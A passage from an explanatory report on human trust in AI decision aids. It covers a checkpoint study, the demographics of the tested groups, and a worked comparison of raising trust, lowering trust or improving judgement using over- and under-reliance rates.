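This result records what participants said about their trust, not how many reports went unchecked, and nobody used a version without checkpoints for comparison. Participants who trusted unchecked output more also tended to expect the system to save more time (a correlation of 0.30), although none had completed a full review. General enthusiasm for AI could explain both answers.

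Of the 40 people who described themselves as researchers, 12 (30%) had high trust in unchecked output, compared with 10 of the 23 others (43%). The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.38), and the 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 25 points, so researchers could be the more trusting group. Islam and colleagues present the idea that less experienced users are more trusting as a hypothesis for a larger study.

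For this reason, they advise against giving different kinds of users different checkpoints. They suggest stricter checks where a mistake would do the most harm, such as requiring users to open a cited source before accepting the final report.

### Who took part in the tests

None of these studies focused on older people or people with little technical skill, who are central to the common explanation.

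| Measure | People who tested it |
|---|---|
| Short AI-literacy text | Estonian pupils aged 18–19 |
| Two-hour workshop | French pupils aged 13–15 |
| 20-hour course | Physicians in Pakistan |
| Feedback about one's own thinking | 704 participants in an experiment |
| Confidence displays | 240 participants in two experiments, at least 130 of them online |
| Earnings ranges and cautious wording | Gig drivers |
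| Compulsory checkpoints | Mostly software-engineering students and researchers |

The logic-test participants averaged 40 years old in the first experiment and 37 in the second. About two thirds of those in the first had a university degree. The participants in both were comfortable enough with computers to find paid studies online.

Results from such groups may not apply to a 75-year-old who rarely uses a computer. Confidence figures could help her decide which advice to check, or they could give her one more number to interpret. Having to answer before seeing the aid's advice could be harder for someone who struggles to keep a problem's details in mind. Laboratory studies suggest that older people do better when checking is easy, so links to sources and information that stays on the screen are promising features to test with them.

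### Raising trust, lowering it or improving judgement

An organisation can try to increase people's trust in an aid, reduce it, or help them tell good advice from bad. In a hypothetical workplace, staff make yes/no decisions with over-reliance of 60% and under-reliance of 20%, and each measure changes these error rates by 10 points.

| | Over-reliance (%) | Under-reliance (%) | Correct decisions if the aid is right 90% of the time (%) | Correct decisions if it is right 60% of the time (%) |
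|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 20 | 76 | 64 |
| Raise trust | 70 | 10 | 84 | 66 |
| Lower trust | 50 | 30 | 68 | 62 |
| Improve judgement | 50 | 10 | 86 | 74 |

Raising trust works almost as well as improving judgement when the aid is very accurate, and it may be much cheaper, but it hardly helps with the less accurate aid. Lowering trust reduces accuracy in both cases, although a warning about errors is probably the easiest training to provide.

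Lowering trust can still make sense if accepting bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice. With the aid that is right 90% of the time, lower trust makes staff reject nine more good recommendations and accept one fewer bad one in every 100 decisions. This is justified only if accepting a bad recommendation does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one. With the aid that is right 60% of the time, the threshold is one and a half times as much harm.

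To choose between these measures, an organisation needs to know how accurate the aid is on its own cases, and how often its staff accept bad advice or reject good advice. It can find out by testing staff with the aid on a sample of cases with known answers. It can then try a measure with a randomly chosen part of the staff and repeat the test. The results should be examined separately for each group of staff, because the same measure can affect them differently. If trainees accept most bad advice while senior staff reject a lot of good advice, a course that makes everyone more sceptical will help the trainees but lead senior staff to reject even more good advice.
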